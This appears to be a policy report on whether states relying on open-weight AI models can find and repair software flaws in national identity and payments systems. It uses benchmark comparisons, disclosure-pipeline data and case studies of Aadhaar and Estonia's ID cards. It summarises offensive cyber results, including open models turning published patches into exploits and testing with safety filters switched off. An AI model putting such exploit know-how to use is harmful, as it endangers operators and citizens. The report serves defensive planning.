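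| Test | Open-weight model | Best closed models tested |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2: 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| ExploitBench, joint test | Kimi K3: 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
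| Epoch AI's cyber index, October | GLM-5.3: 160 | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: 171 |
| Zero Energy, complete attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | GPT-6 Astra: every completed run |

An open-weight model can be less than five months behind by AISI's measure and still fail every time at something the newest closed model does reliably, because closed models improved in large jumps in 2026. The loss of protection depends on how much closed models have improved since they performed at the open-weight model's level, which a lag in months doesn't measure.

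### Why the estimates differ

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 30-step attack 55% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes only 4%. This is why Irregular thinks open-weight models lack reliability over long jobs more than they lack security knowledge. Searching code for flaws is more like the narrow tasks, because an operator can split the code into files and repeat failed runs. The short lag on narrow tasks is therefore probably the better guide to how well an open-weight model would scan code. The larger gap on long tasks is more relevant to proving that several flaws combine into one attack.

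Token limits could also penalise a model that solves tasks slowly. AISI checked this by repeating its narrow tests on a fuller set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the usual limit. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. In The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it had lost track of the plan.

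The same model can also score differently depending on how much effort testers put into setting it up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai. A state with good engineers might therefore get more from an open-weight model than the testers did, and so might an attacker. Either could try to restore the offensive skills that Moonshot held back in K3.1 Pro.

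Safeguards reduce the advantage that ordinary customers get from the American models. CAISI and AISI switched off the outer layer of filters to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions. The tests therefore better reflect the advantage of a vetted user, or of an attacker who has got around the filters, than that of a bank with a standard subscription.

Estimates also depend on which closed model researchers use for comparison, as the early tests of a weaker Mythos Preview showed. Mythos 5 was the frontier model in June, not in December. For a state, the most useful comparison is with the model it could get. In July, an operator outside Anthropic's partner programme could choose between GLM-5.2, which scored 21% on ExploitBench, and Opus 4.8, which scored 38% with its filters off. Mythos Preview scored 57%, but that was relevant to the operator only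 as a measure of what an attacker might have.

Open-weight models may lag further behind closed models in cyber skill than in general ability. They have averaged four months behind on Epoch AI's general index since January, but were six to seven months behind on its cyber index in October. The cyber index mostly tests exploitation, where closed models have improved fastest, so it may overstate the lag in finding and repairing flaws.

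### Tests of defence

Nearly all these evaluations measure attacks on undefended networks, where an attacker can keep trying after a failure. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a payments switch with a monitoring team, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm. The best models' reliability could therefore be a greater advantage against a well-defended system than the tests suggest.

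There is even less evidence on detecting intruders. Of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's June index, only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. It tests whether models can read reports about attackers' methods and write rules that would detect those methods in a system's logs. None of the comparisons above between open and closed models measures this skill, although monitoring teams spend much of their time on this work.

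Researchers have studied repair more. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests models on finding, proving and patching 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects. But a model may pass such tests by remembering published patches from its training data, a problem that *PatchBench* (2026) highlights.

In November, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by inserting new flaws into real open-source programs. The researchers gave eleven models 250 tasks, with four attempts at each and an hour per attempt. Each model received the code and a description of the possible threats, but was not told how many flaws there were, what they were or where. A repair passed only if it blocked the researchers' exploits and the program still worked. Some of the results follow.

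| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45.6% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% |

K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks but was 22 points behind Opus 5.5 on a first attempt at repair. V4.1 Flash, from a developer that usually publishes its weights, was less than 10 points behind at about a fiftieth of the price, and with four attempts it did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. A state that chose its fallback model by attack scores might therefore choose the wrong one. Mistral's model, the only one in the table from a middle-power developer, was about level with K3.1 Pro.

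The four-attempt figures somewhat overstate what a real operator would achieve, because an operator has no hidden set of exploits to show which attempt worked. Part of the gap may come from the harness, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ran in their developers' own coding tools, while the DeepSeek, Mistral, Kimi and GLM models ran in a general-purpose one. Refusals counted as failures, which could have lowered the closed models' scores and made the gap look smaller.

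Suppose a system has ten flaws, each as hard to repair as an average task in the benchmark. After four attempts at each flaw, Opus 5.5 would leave about two unrepaired, V4.1 Flash between two and three, and K3.1 Pro between three and four. If the flaws were independent, the chance of repairing all ten would be about 10% with Opus 5.5, 5% with V4.1 Flash and 1% with K3.1 Pro, so an operator using any one of them would probably leave at least one flaw for an attacker to find. Combining models helps more than choosing the best one. Opus 5.5 alone solved 198 of the 250 tasks, while Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder together solved 226.

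The models did worst on flaws in authentication and sessions, which determine who is logged in and for how long. These are the flaws an identity system most needs help with. The best model succeeded on only about 60% of attempts, and the average across all eleven models was 46.5%.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, found quite a different ranking. They tested seven combinations of model and harness on flaws in five programs, using tasks with no published solutions. GLM-5.3, which came last in CWE-bench, had the highest average repair score, at 0.32 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.22 and Kimi K3 0.13. Each average comes from only nine or ten results, and the researchers chose programs they knew well, so the ranking could easily change with different programs. The low scores are more informative than the ranking, since even the best system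 earned only about a third of the available repair credit.

The same study gives a reason to expect frontier models to have a smaller advantage in repair than in attack. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 161 working attacks and 175 successful repairs. In the same harness, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two months later, wrote 201 attacks but only 178 repairs. Two models from one company can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, a defender with an older model would lose more of its ability to prove that flaws are exploitable than to fix them.

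Neither result means that operators can safely trust automatic repair. In 92 of 524 checks in which a defender had blocked the first exploit, Heldt and colleagues found another exploit that still worked. An operator would need people to look for such variants whether it used an open-weight model or the best closed one.

### One flaw and three attackers

Suppose a national login system contains a flaw that only a newly released closed model can find. Open-weight models reach the same level 180 days later. Anyone who gets a good enough model finds the flaw within ten days, and the operator needs another 30 days to repair it after finding it. One attacker has the closed model, perhaps because the attacker belongs to a state with a frontier developer. A second attacker has only open-weight models. A third has neither and depends on exploits that other people publish.

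The table below gives illustrative figures for how many days each attacker could use the flaw. In the first two rows, the flaw is in the operator's private code. In the last two, it is in shared software, someone else with the best model reports it, and the maintainer publishes a repair on day 60. The attacker with open weights works out an exploit from the repair within a day, and the third attacker downloads one after a week.

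| Operator's position | Attacker with the best model | Attacker with open weights | Attacker with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code, best model | 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Private code, open weights only | 210 days | 30 days | 0 |
| Shared software, open weights only, installs the repair in 30 days | 80 days | 29 days | 23 days |
| Shared software, open weights only, installs the repair in 3 days | 53 days | 2 days | 0 |

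For private code, having only the weaker model adds 180 days of exposure to the best-equipped attacker, though that attacker would still have to obtain the code or reverse-engineer the program. The operator also loses its head start over the attacker with open weights, because both get a capable model on the same day. The six-month lag makes no difference against the attacker with neither kind of model.

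Shared software is different because other defenders are searching it too. An operator with a weaker model benefits from their work as soon as the maintainer publishes a repair, but so do attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox repairs into working exploits before the updates reached users. This worked for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Finding those flaws may have required a better model, but GLM-5.3 could exploit them once the repairs were public. After a repair is published, installing it quickly matters more for the operator than having a better model.

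Many criminals resemble the third attacker. In September, Sanabria (2026) argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers had little need for new flaws because years-old ones still worked. Sanabria had also seen no rise in the use of zero-days. The wave of serious flaws disclosed in October makes that less reassuring, but Lambert points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would also have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

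The example assumes a flaw that only the best model can find, and nobody knows how common such flaws are. CWE-bench gives a rough indication. Its three leading models together solved at least 42 tasks, or 17% of the total, that V4.1 Flash failed to solve in four attempts. The comparison favours the leaders, which had twelve attempts between them to Flash's four. The flaws were also inserted into open-source programs, so the share could be higher or lower in an identity register's private code.

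The six-month lag also recurs with each better closed model. If one appears every three months, an operator that relies only on open weights is always exposed to someone with a newer model, because each period of exposure begins before the last one ends. A state can avoid most of this exposure without continuous access to the frontier. In the example, the operator needs the best model only for the ten days after its release to find the flaw, and can use its own machines for the rest of the year. A cut-off like June's that began on the release date and lasted 18 days would extend the operator's exposure to the best-equipped attacker from 30 days to 48, and a permanent cut-off would extend it to 210.

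## Whether finding flaws or repairing them is the limit

An operator using the best closed model can find a flaw months earlier than with an open-weight model, but the system stays vulnerable until someone repairs the flaw. Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the most public evidence on whether repairs can keep up with discovery.

### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

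Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. It withheld details to protect users who had not yet updated. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected to having to take the company's word for it.

The severity ratings may also be too high. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, the same correction would reduce their total to about 6,200.

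### From suspected flaw to installed repair

Anthropic publishes much more about the open-source scan. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside specialists reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The specialists confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it after review | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported it without the same review | 3,225 |
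| The maintainer responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a repair | 629 |
| Operators installed the repair | no figure |

The first bottleneck is human review. Between late August and early November, the models flagged about 11,800 new suspected flaws, while the specialists reviewed fewer than 1,400. At that pace they would need more than four years to review the rest. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them. This gets reports out faster but leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

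The second bottleneck is repair. In May maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share had risen to 12%. Over those five months, maintainers received reports of about 650 more flaws a month and patched about 100. Some of the gap is delay, because maintainers normally had 90 days before Anthropic published a flaw. But by May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

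VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, gives a lower figure of 217 repairs, based on Anthropic's ledger, a separate record of individual findings. That figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself has linked 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic. The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of the company's own. The number of duplicates therefore doesn't support VulnCheck's view that other people found and fixed those flaws first.

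According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. That number may rise, and many attacks go unnoticed. Still, the finding suggests that an operator can be reasonably safe with a long backlog if it repairs the right flaws first.

### Why national systems are slow to repair

Companies that own their code can repair it much faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers to accept a change. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of these fixes may have been trivial, so the totals aren't directly comparable with the 629 open-source repairs. A national operator has this speed advantage only for code it wrote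 itself.

Even there, old code slows repairs. The engineers who wrote a pension or tax system may have retired without leaving tests that would show whether a change breaks something, and a one-line repair can then take weeks of checking. Maintainers also stop repairing old versions of shared software, so a ministry that still runs one has to move the whole application to a newer version before it can install the repair.

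A supplier that owns the source code may want to test a repair for all its customers before releasing it to any. In the meantime, the operator can block the kind of request that triggers the flaw or turn off the affected feature. Contracts can set a deadline for repairs and give the state the right to see and change the code if the supplier misses it.

A payments switch also has to keep running while engineers update it. With several identical servers, they can update one at a time and send traffic to the others. This does not work if the repair changes the format of a message or database record, since the old and new servers could no longer read each other's data. Engineers then need a planned shutdown, or an intermediate version that can read both formats.

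Finally, thousands of banks or agencies may have to install the same repair. If each of 1,000 banks has a 99% chance of installing it within two weeks, about ten will be late, and the chance that all of them finish on time is less than one in 20,000. The operator can disconnect the late ones, but their customers would then be unable to pay.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows for these problems. Where software may need more time, such as in critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor. Otherwise, for reports sent from January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic shortened the deadlines because different people are increasingly finding the same flaws, so an extension protects an operator from publication by Anthropic but not from others who find the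 flaw.

### A queue with invented numbers

This example shows when it is worth paying to find more flaws. Each month, a model flags 100 suspected flaws in an operator's systems, of which 60 are real, and the engineers can repair 40.

| Change | Real flaws found each month | Repairs each month | Repairs in a year | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 480 | 240 |
| Double discovery | 120 | 40 | 480 | 960 |
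| Double repair capacity | 60 | 60 | 720 | 0 |
| Double both | 120 | 80 | 960 | 480 |

Doubling discovery quadruples the backlog without adding any repairs, whereas doubling repair capacity adds 240 repairs a year and clears the backlog. The engineers could then repair 20 more flaws a month than are found, so discovery becomes the limit. An operator that has never scanned its own code also starts out limited by discovery, because its engineers could repair flaws but have no list of them.

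The backlog makes discovery look worse than it is, because the flaws were in the system before anyone found them. A longer list also gives the engineers more choice about what to repair. If one real flaw in ten is critical, they would learn of 12 critical flaws a month instead of six. If someone can tell which flaws are critical, the engineers could repair those 12 first, fixing twice as many critical flaws with the same total number of repairs.

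Checking reports also takes time that engineers could spend on repairs. Suppose the team has 100 working days a month, and needs a fifth of a day to check a report and two days to repair a flaw. With 100 reports, checking takes 20 days, leaving time for 40 repairs. With 200 reports, checking takes 40 days, and repairs fall to 30. A better model could prevent that loss by proving that each flaw is real, so that checking takes half as long.

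### The October disclosures

In October 2026 a wave of critical flaws in widely used software put many operators worldwide in this position at once. The two most serious were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, and let attackers run code on a server without a password. One of them occurred when a request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was still preparing data. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that PHP could leave that data half-prepared and later treat it as valid.

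PHP's developers had known about that flaw for two years. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) says that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an audit that reported it in 2024. But the developers could not agree on a repair, and nobody could see how to turn the flaw into an attack. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, then used frontier models to do so. A middle-power government had therefore already paid for the discovery without a frontier model, and the models added proof that the flaw was dangerous.

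PHP's repair of the flaws went badly. Identifiers for them leaked on about 20 October, and PHP brought its release forward to the next day. Attackers were already using the flaws by then. The PHP Foundation partly blamed Chainguard, which had published its own fixes six hours before the agreed time. Chainguard belongs to Athena, the coalition that repairs flaws before disclosure, so even experienced partners can disrupt a coordinated release.

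Silcock lists much of the British government's web presence and Japanese banking systems among those affected. Many operators shut down servers while they waited. A country with Mythos could have written its own emergency repair, but would have had to test and maintain it alone. Everyone else depended on the PHP security team, which *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. After the release moved forward, a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages that operators could install, according to *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026).

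Two days after the release, another PHP flaw became public, and operators waited about four weeks for PHP to announce a repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including a gap left by the October repair (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so operators that had updated promptly in October had to update again.

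Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber responders were strained, but takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. Between The Hacks' *Black October* warns against treating every disclosure as an emergency, since a serious flaw is not urgent for every organisation. An identity operator can repair the servers that strangers can reach before those on a closed network, but only if it has an accurate list of its systems. Even then, a small country's few specialists may have to work on several emergencies in one week.

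A country that relies on PHP would probably gain more from helping to fund PHP's security team than from paying for another scan. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation attributes a months-long delay in one of the repairs to a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus. Money can fix the shortage, but the project itself has to change how it makes decisions, and it has begun to do so.

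### Repairs written by AI

AI can also write the repairs. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to do this and to check new code before release, which keeps some flaws out of the repair backlog. Anthropic also sends maintainers a suggested patch with its reports when it can.

There is little public evidence on how many of these repairs people accept. Companies patched 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, but Anthropic did not say how many suggested repairs they rejected. Its open-source dashboard does not separate repairs written by AI from those written by people. The best evidence on quality therefore comes from benchmarks such as CWE-bench, where even the top model's first attempt failed about a third of the time. At that failure rate, AI drafts can save engineers a lot of work, but an identity operator should review them before installing them.

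Anthropic deliberately requires a person to approve every patch in the scanning service it opened to business customers in August, according to TNW (2026). The company also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which supports repairs, automated patching and designs that rule out whole classes of flaw. But the credits pay for model use, and projects like PHP are mainly short of people.

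Even if AI could draft perfect patches instantly, most of the delay in repairing a national system would remain. If a repair takes 30 days, with five for writing the patch, five for review, ten for testing and ten for installation, instant drafting would cut the total to 25. If AI also halved the testing time, the total would fall to 20. To cut it to a few days, the operator would need automatic tests, spare servers and staff with standing permission to restart live systems, all of which a middle power can arrange without a frontier model.

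### Protection from models a country never uses

Once a maintainer releases a repair, any country can install it, no matter who found the flaw. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since repaired the flaw. Claude also found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, and some of these led to repairs in OpenSSH, a standard tool for managing servers remotely (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*).

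Other examples are closer to national infrastructure. Anthropic's published list includes a flaw in the PostgreSQL database that anyone able to reach the server could trigger without logging in. An attacker could make the program call itself endlessly by alternating two kinds of request for encryption. The list also includes flaws in OpenSC, which reads smart cards, including some national identity cards, and in DHIS2, a data system used by many health ministries. A country can benefit from such work even if it has no access to Claude. Foreigners could still download open-source repairs after the US order of June stopped them from using Anthropic's newest models.

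This protection does not cover a state's private code or its settings. It can also miss an open-source project that few people use or that a state has modified. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* accepts established projects with a critical impact and normally excludes modified copies. A government that has adapted an open-source identity platform would probably have to scan its version itself. It could use more of other people's repairs if it kept its changes small and offered them to the original project.

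Operators can also install a repair and remain exposed. Alpine Linux, which makes an operating system, upgraded GitLab, the program that stored its code. The upgrade did not repair a flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on, and Alpine discovered this after an attacker tried to exploit the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab* (2026). Alpine then rebuilt the server. An operator should therefore keep a list of every component in its products and test whether the attack still works after an update.

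Other people's repairs also don't cover the flaws that an intelligence agency finds and keeps for its own operations. Operators will have less time to install the repairs that are published. From January, Anthropic will share full technical details of a flaw 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. An operator that updates once a quarter could then spend two months running software with a flaw that anyone can read about.

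## What the record of national identity systems shows

Most flaws that frontier models have found are coding mistakes. National identity systems have failed in other ways too. Partner organisations have skipped their security audits, a matching system has given one person two identities, and chips have generated weak secret keys. A better model would have helped much more with some of these failures than with others.

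Four questions help in assessing each incident: what failed; whether the operator, an outsider or an attacker found it; whether scanning the code with a strong model would have caught it; and what limited the damage. People who already know where a flaw was can easily overestimate the model's chance of finding it, so a fair answer to the third question has to consider whether the operator had the code and any reason to look there. The public record is skewed the other way, and probably contains too few of the failures that only a strong model could have prevented, because spies who enter a register through a zero-day try to leave no trace.

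### Aadhaar's central database and its partners

Aadhaar gives each resident of India a 12-digit number linked to ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs it and answers about 100 million identity checks a day. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reports that UIDAI is preparing for up to three times as many.

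The central database releases very little information. In *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search*, Koner, Naik and colleagues (2026) explain that the capturing device encrypts each fingerprint and that stored biometric data never leaves the database. When a bank checks a customer's fingerprint, the database returns only a yes or no. Most of the paper's authors work for UIDAI, so this is the operator's own description.

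UIDAI lets its partners store Aadhaar numbers together with the holder's name, address and photograph, so a careless partner can expose many people's details without anyone accessing the central database. SFLC India's *UIDAI / Aadhaar* (2017) began a catalogue of leaks in April 2017, after two months of frequent news reports about exposed Aadhaar numbers. Such reports are evidence that someone holding the numbers failed to protect them, but not that anyone broke into UIDAI.

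The most detailed official account is *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, that mainly covers the five years to March 2019. Its chapter on security describes no theft from the central database, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because the auditors could not get the Authority's files on information security. They noted that the database had an international security certificate and that India's agency for critical infrastructure had declared it a protected system.

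The auditors found much more wrong with the partners. UIDAI's rules require every organisation that sends identity checks to have a certified specialist audit its systems once a year. UIDAI can also audit these organisations itself.

| Year | Organisations sending checks | Audited by a certified specialist | Audited by UIDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 223 | 2 | no data |
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 | 8 |
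| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 | 8 |

In the last of these years, at least 90 organisations had no audit of either kind. Specialists audited only nine of the 27 companies that carry requests to the database. UIDAI replied that the share of organisations submitting audits had risen steadily, from about 35% to 52%. But the number that specialists audited fell from 121 to 106 over the same period, and the share rose only because so many organisations left the system.

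Older fingerprint readers were another weak point because they handed the fingerprint to the partner's software, which then encrypted it and might have been able to keep a copy. In January 2017 UIDAI ordered partners to switch by June to readers that encrypt the fingerprint themselves, but it later extended the deadline to April 2018. In the year to March 2018 UIDAI handled about 3.85 billion electronic customer checks, and the auditors found no assurance that partners' software had been unable to store biometrics. UIDAI answered that the risk ended with the change of readers. That answer has some merit because the new readers are designed to reject stored fingerprints, which makes an old copy much less useful to a thief.

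UIDAI also told partners to keep Aadhaar numbers in a separate secure store. It did not specify an encryption method or key strength, and it relied on the partners' audit reports to check that they had complied.

The national auditor found that supervision had failed here. A strong model could have scanned the partners' software, but only if UIDAI had made them hand it over. Money would not have been the obstacle, since a search on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD search for each of the 204 organisations would cost about $4 million in total in model use. The auditors recommended suspending partners that miss their annual audit, which needs no AI.

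In April 2026 a retired senior official argued in ThePrint's *AI model Claude Mythos has alarmed the US* that Mythos could find flaws in India's identity and payments systems before an adversary did. This may be true of UIDAI's central software. The auditors did not settle the question, because they examined compliance and contracts rather than code. The documented problem with UIDAI's partners, however, was that UIDAI did not check them.

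Apps are more promising targets for a scan. *உமாங் செயலி பாதுகாப்புக் குறைபாடு* (July 2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu, reported that security flaws in the Indian government's UMANG app put Aadhaar and retirement-savings data at risk. India had announced tests of Aadhaar and government logins in May, but it is unclear whether they covered UMANG.

Trikanad (2026), in *The Aadhaar Paradox*, argues that audits have exposed Aadhaar's weaknesses without leading to systemic change, though the new biometric readers were such a change. UIDAI agreed to have every partner audited within three years, but that promise is not very reassuring, because UIDAI already required annual audits when most partners were skipping them. The outcome also matters abroad, because Trikanad counts at least ten countries that have signed agreements with India to share its digital systems, and they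 could copy the database without the means to supervise those who use it.

### Duplicate identities and foreign matching software

UIDAI compares the biometrics of each new applicant with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody gets two Aadhaar numbers. By November 2019 it had cancelled about 475,000 duplicates, or only roughly 0.04% of all numbers. UIDAI found some of these cases only because residents complained, including 860 at the Bengaluru office in 2018–19. The auditors also saw reports of different people receiving numbers based on the same biometric data.

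Scanning code for flaws would not have prevented most of this. UIDAI blamed poor-quality biometrics, and Koner and colleagues explain that manual workers often have worn or cut fingerprints. Fraudsters also present fake or mismatched biometrics that are not already in the database, so the search finds no match. Better image checks and better-trained staff at enrolment centres would help more than a better tool for finding flaws in code.

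Much of the matching software in India's Aadhaar is foreign. The first suppliers, named in 2010, were Accenture, the American company L1 Identity Solutions, and Mahindra Satyam working with the French company Morpho (Business Standard's *Mahindra Satyam-led consortium bags UIDAI contract*). Kitamura (2026), in *India’s Aadhaar Shows Foreign Dependencies Reach Beyond US-China*, writes that Japan's NEC supplied the fingerprint matching at the core of Aadhaar. In 2021 UIDAI chose Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, and India's Tata Consultancy Services for a new system (Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology to provide biometric de-duplication software for India's Aadhaar program*).

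Kitamura thinks NEC has escaped scrutiny because Indian debates about sovereignty concentrate on the United States and China. That criticism is fair, since a hidden fault in the matching software would do the same harm wherever the software was made. But India has kept some control by using three systems at once and changing suppliers. When one system flags a duplicate, another checks it before UIDAI rejects the applicant. This protects honest applicants from a false match but does less against fraud, because a duplicate that the first system misses may never reach the second.

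UIDAI could also have used its contracts to control its suppliers, but the auditors found that it had imposed no penalties when the matching systems fell short of the agreed performance.

UIDAI is now building a replacement called Bharat ABIS. Koner and colleagues took open-source designs for recognising faces, fingerprints and irises and trained them on anonymised Aadhaar data. The system represents each person as a list of 3,456 numbers and compares a new applicant's list with all the others. In a test against 20 million enrolled people, it wrongly flagged 35 of 34,812 new applicants and missed 18 of 37,835 known duplicates. It matched or outperformed the three commercial systems, although UIDAI ran the comparison itself and had only one result for each of them.

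Larger databases are harder to search accurately, because every extra person is another chance of a false match. Against 220 million people, Bharat ABIS missed 0.3% of duplicates, six times the rate in the smaller test, even though the researchers accepted five times as many false alarms. The full database has 1.55 billion records, and Koner and colleagues say that scaling to that size will require significant innovations. It would also take about 310 Nvidia H100 chips, since each holds the data of 5 million people. India would then depend less on foreign matching software but still need American hardware.

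Bharat ABIS supports the case for narrow national models. UIDAI has training data that no foreign company can get, and the task stays the same from year to year. Part of the system already runs in live fingerprint checks, where combining it with a supplier's software roughly halved the failure rate. Finding software flaws is a much broader task, so success with Bharat ABIS doesn't mean India could match Mythos as cheaply.

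### Estonia's weak keys

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to services and sign documents. A chip in each card holds a secret key, and certificates link the matching public key to the cardholder. Cards issued from October 2014 had chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, whose software made keys that were easier to break than they should have been.

The keys were a type called RSA. Each public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out which two. Infineon's software picked primes that followed a pattern, which greatly reduced the possibilities an attacker had to try. With enough computing power, someone with only the public key could recover the secret key and impersonate the cardholder.

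The pattern also made the weak keys easy to recognise. Dividing a weak key's product by certain small primes left only some of the possible remainders, so each prime provided a test. If an ordinary key had an even chance of passing each of 21 such tests, it would pass them all only about once in 2 million times. A key that passes them all therefore almost certainly came from the faulty software.

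An international team of academics told Estonia about the possible vulnerability in its ID-card chip on 30 August 2017, and the government announced it six days later (Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017)). Former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves said that Infineon had known since February and that neither it nor Gemalto, which made the cards, had told Estonia. If he is right, Estonia lost about six months of preparation time.

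Scanning Estonia's own code would not have found this flaw, since it was in software belonging to the chip maker, Infineon. A strong model with access to Infineon's source code might have found it. But Estonia could have detected it without any source code by testing whether its hundreds of thousands of public keys looked random. A model could help design such tests today, though the academics found the flaw without one.

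The repair depended on Estonia's existing system for updating cards over the internet. The chips could also use elliptic-curve keys, which avoided the faulty RSA software. Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, reports in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that engineers settled on this solution quickly because they had few alternatives. Most of the time went on writing and testing the new card software, adjusting the update system, and preparing banks and other services to accept the new keys. The government sent those services test cards before it opened the updates to the public. According to the authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, cardholders then had to download new software and follow the on-screen instructions.

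On 3 November, after the academics published their research, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) gives the final figures.

| Measure | Cards |
|---|---|
| All identity cards | 1.3 million |
| Certificates suspended in November 2017 | 760,000 |
| Used electronically in the previous year | 520,000 |
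| Renewed by the end of March 2018 | 494,000 |
| Certificates revoked by 1 April 2018 | nearly 300,000 |

The authority knew of no case of anyone misusing the flaw. The renewals covered 95% of the cards that people used electronically. Most of the cards that lost their certificates had not been used electronically for a year, though about 30,000 had been used at least once. Every card remained valid as a physical identity and travel document.

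Time stamps protected signatures people had already made. A signed document in Estonia carries a record of when it was signed, which can show that the signature predates public knowledge of the flaw. Without that record, every contract signed with an affected card since 2014 might have been open to challenge.

Estonia had a second login, Mobile-ID, which did not use the faulty chips. It had about 160,000 users, less than a third of the number who used their cards electronically. It was a useful fallback for people who had it, but it could not replace the card for everyone overnight. Raieste and colleagues now want the country to use such alternatives routinely.

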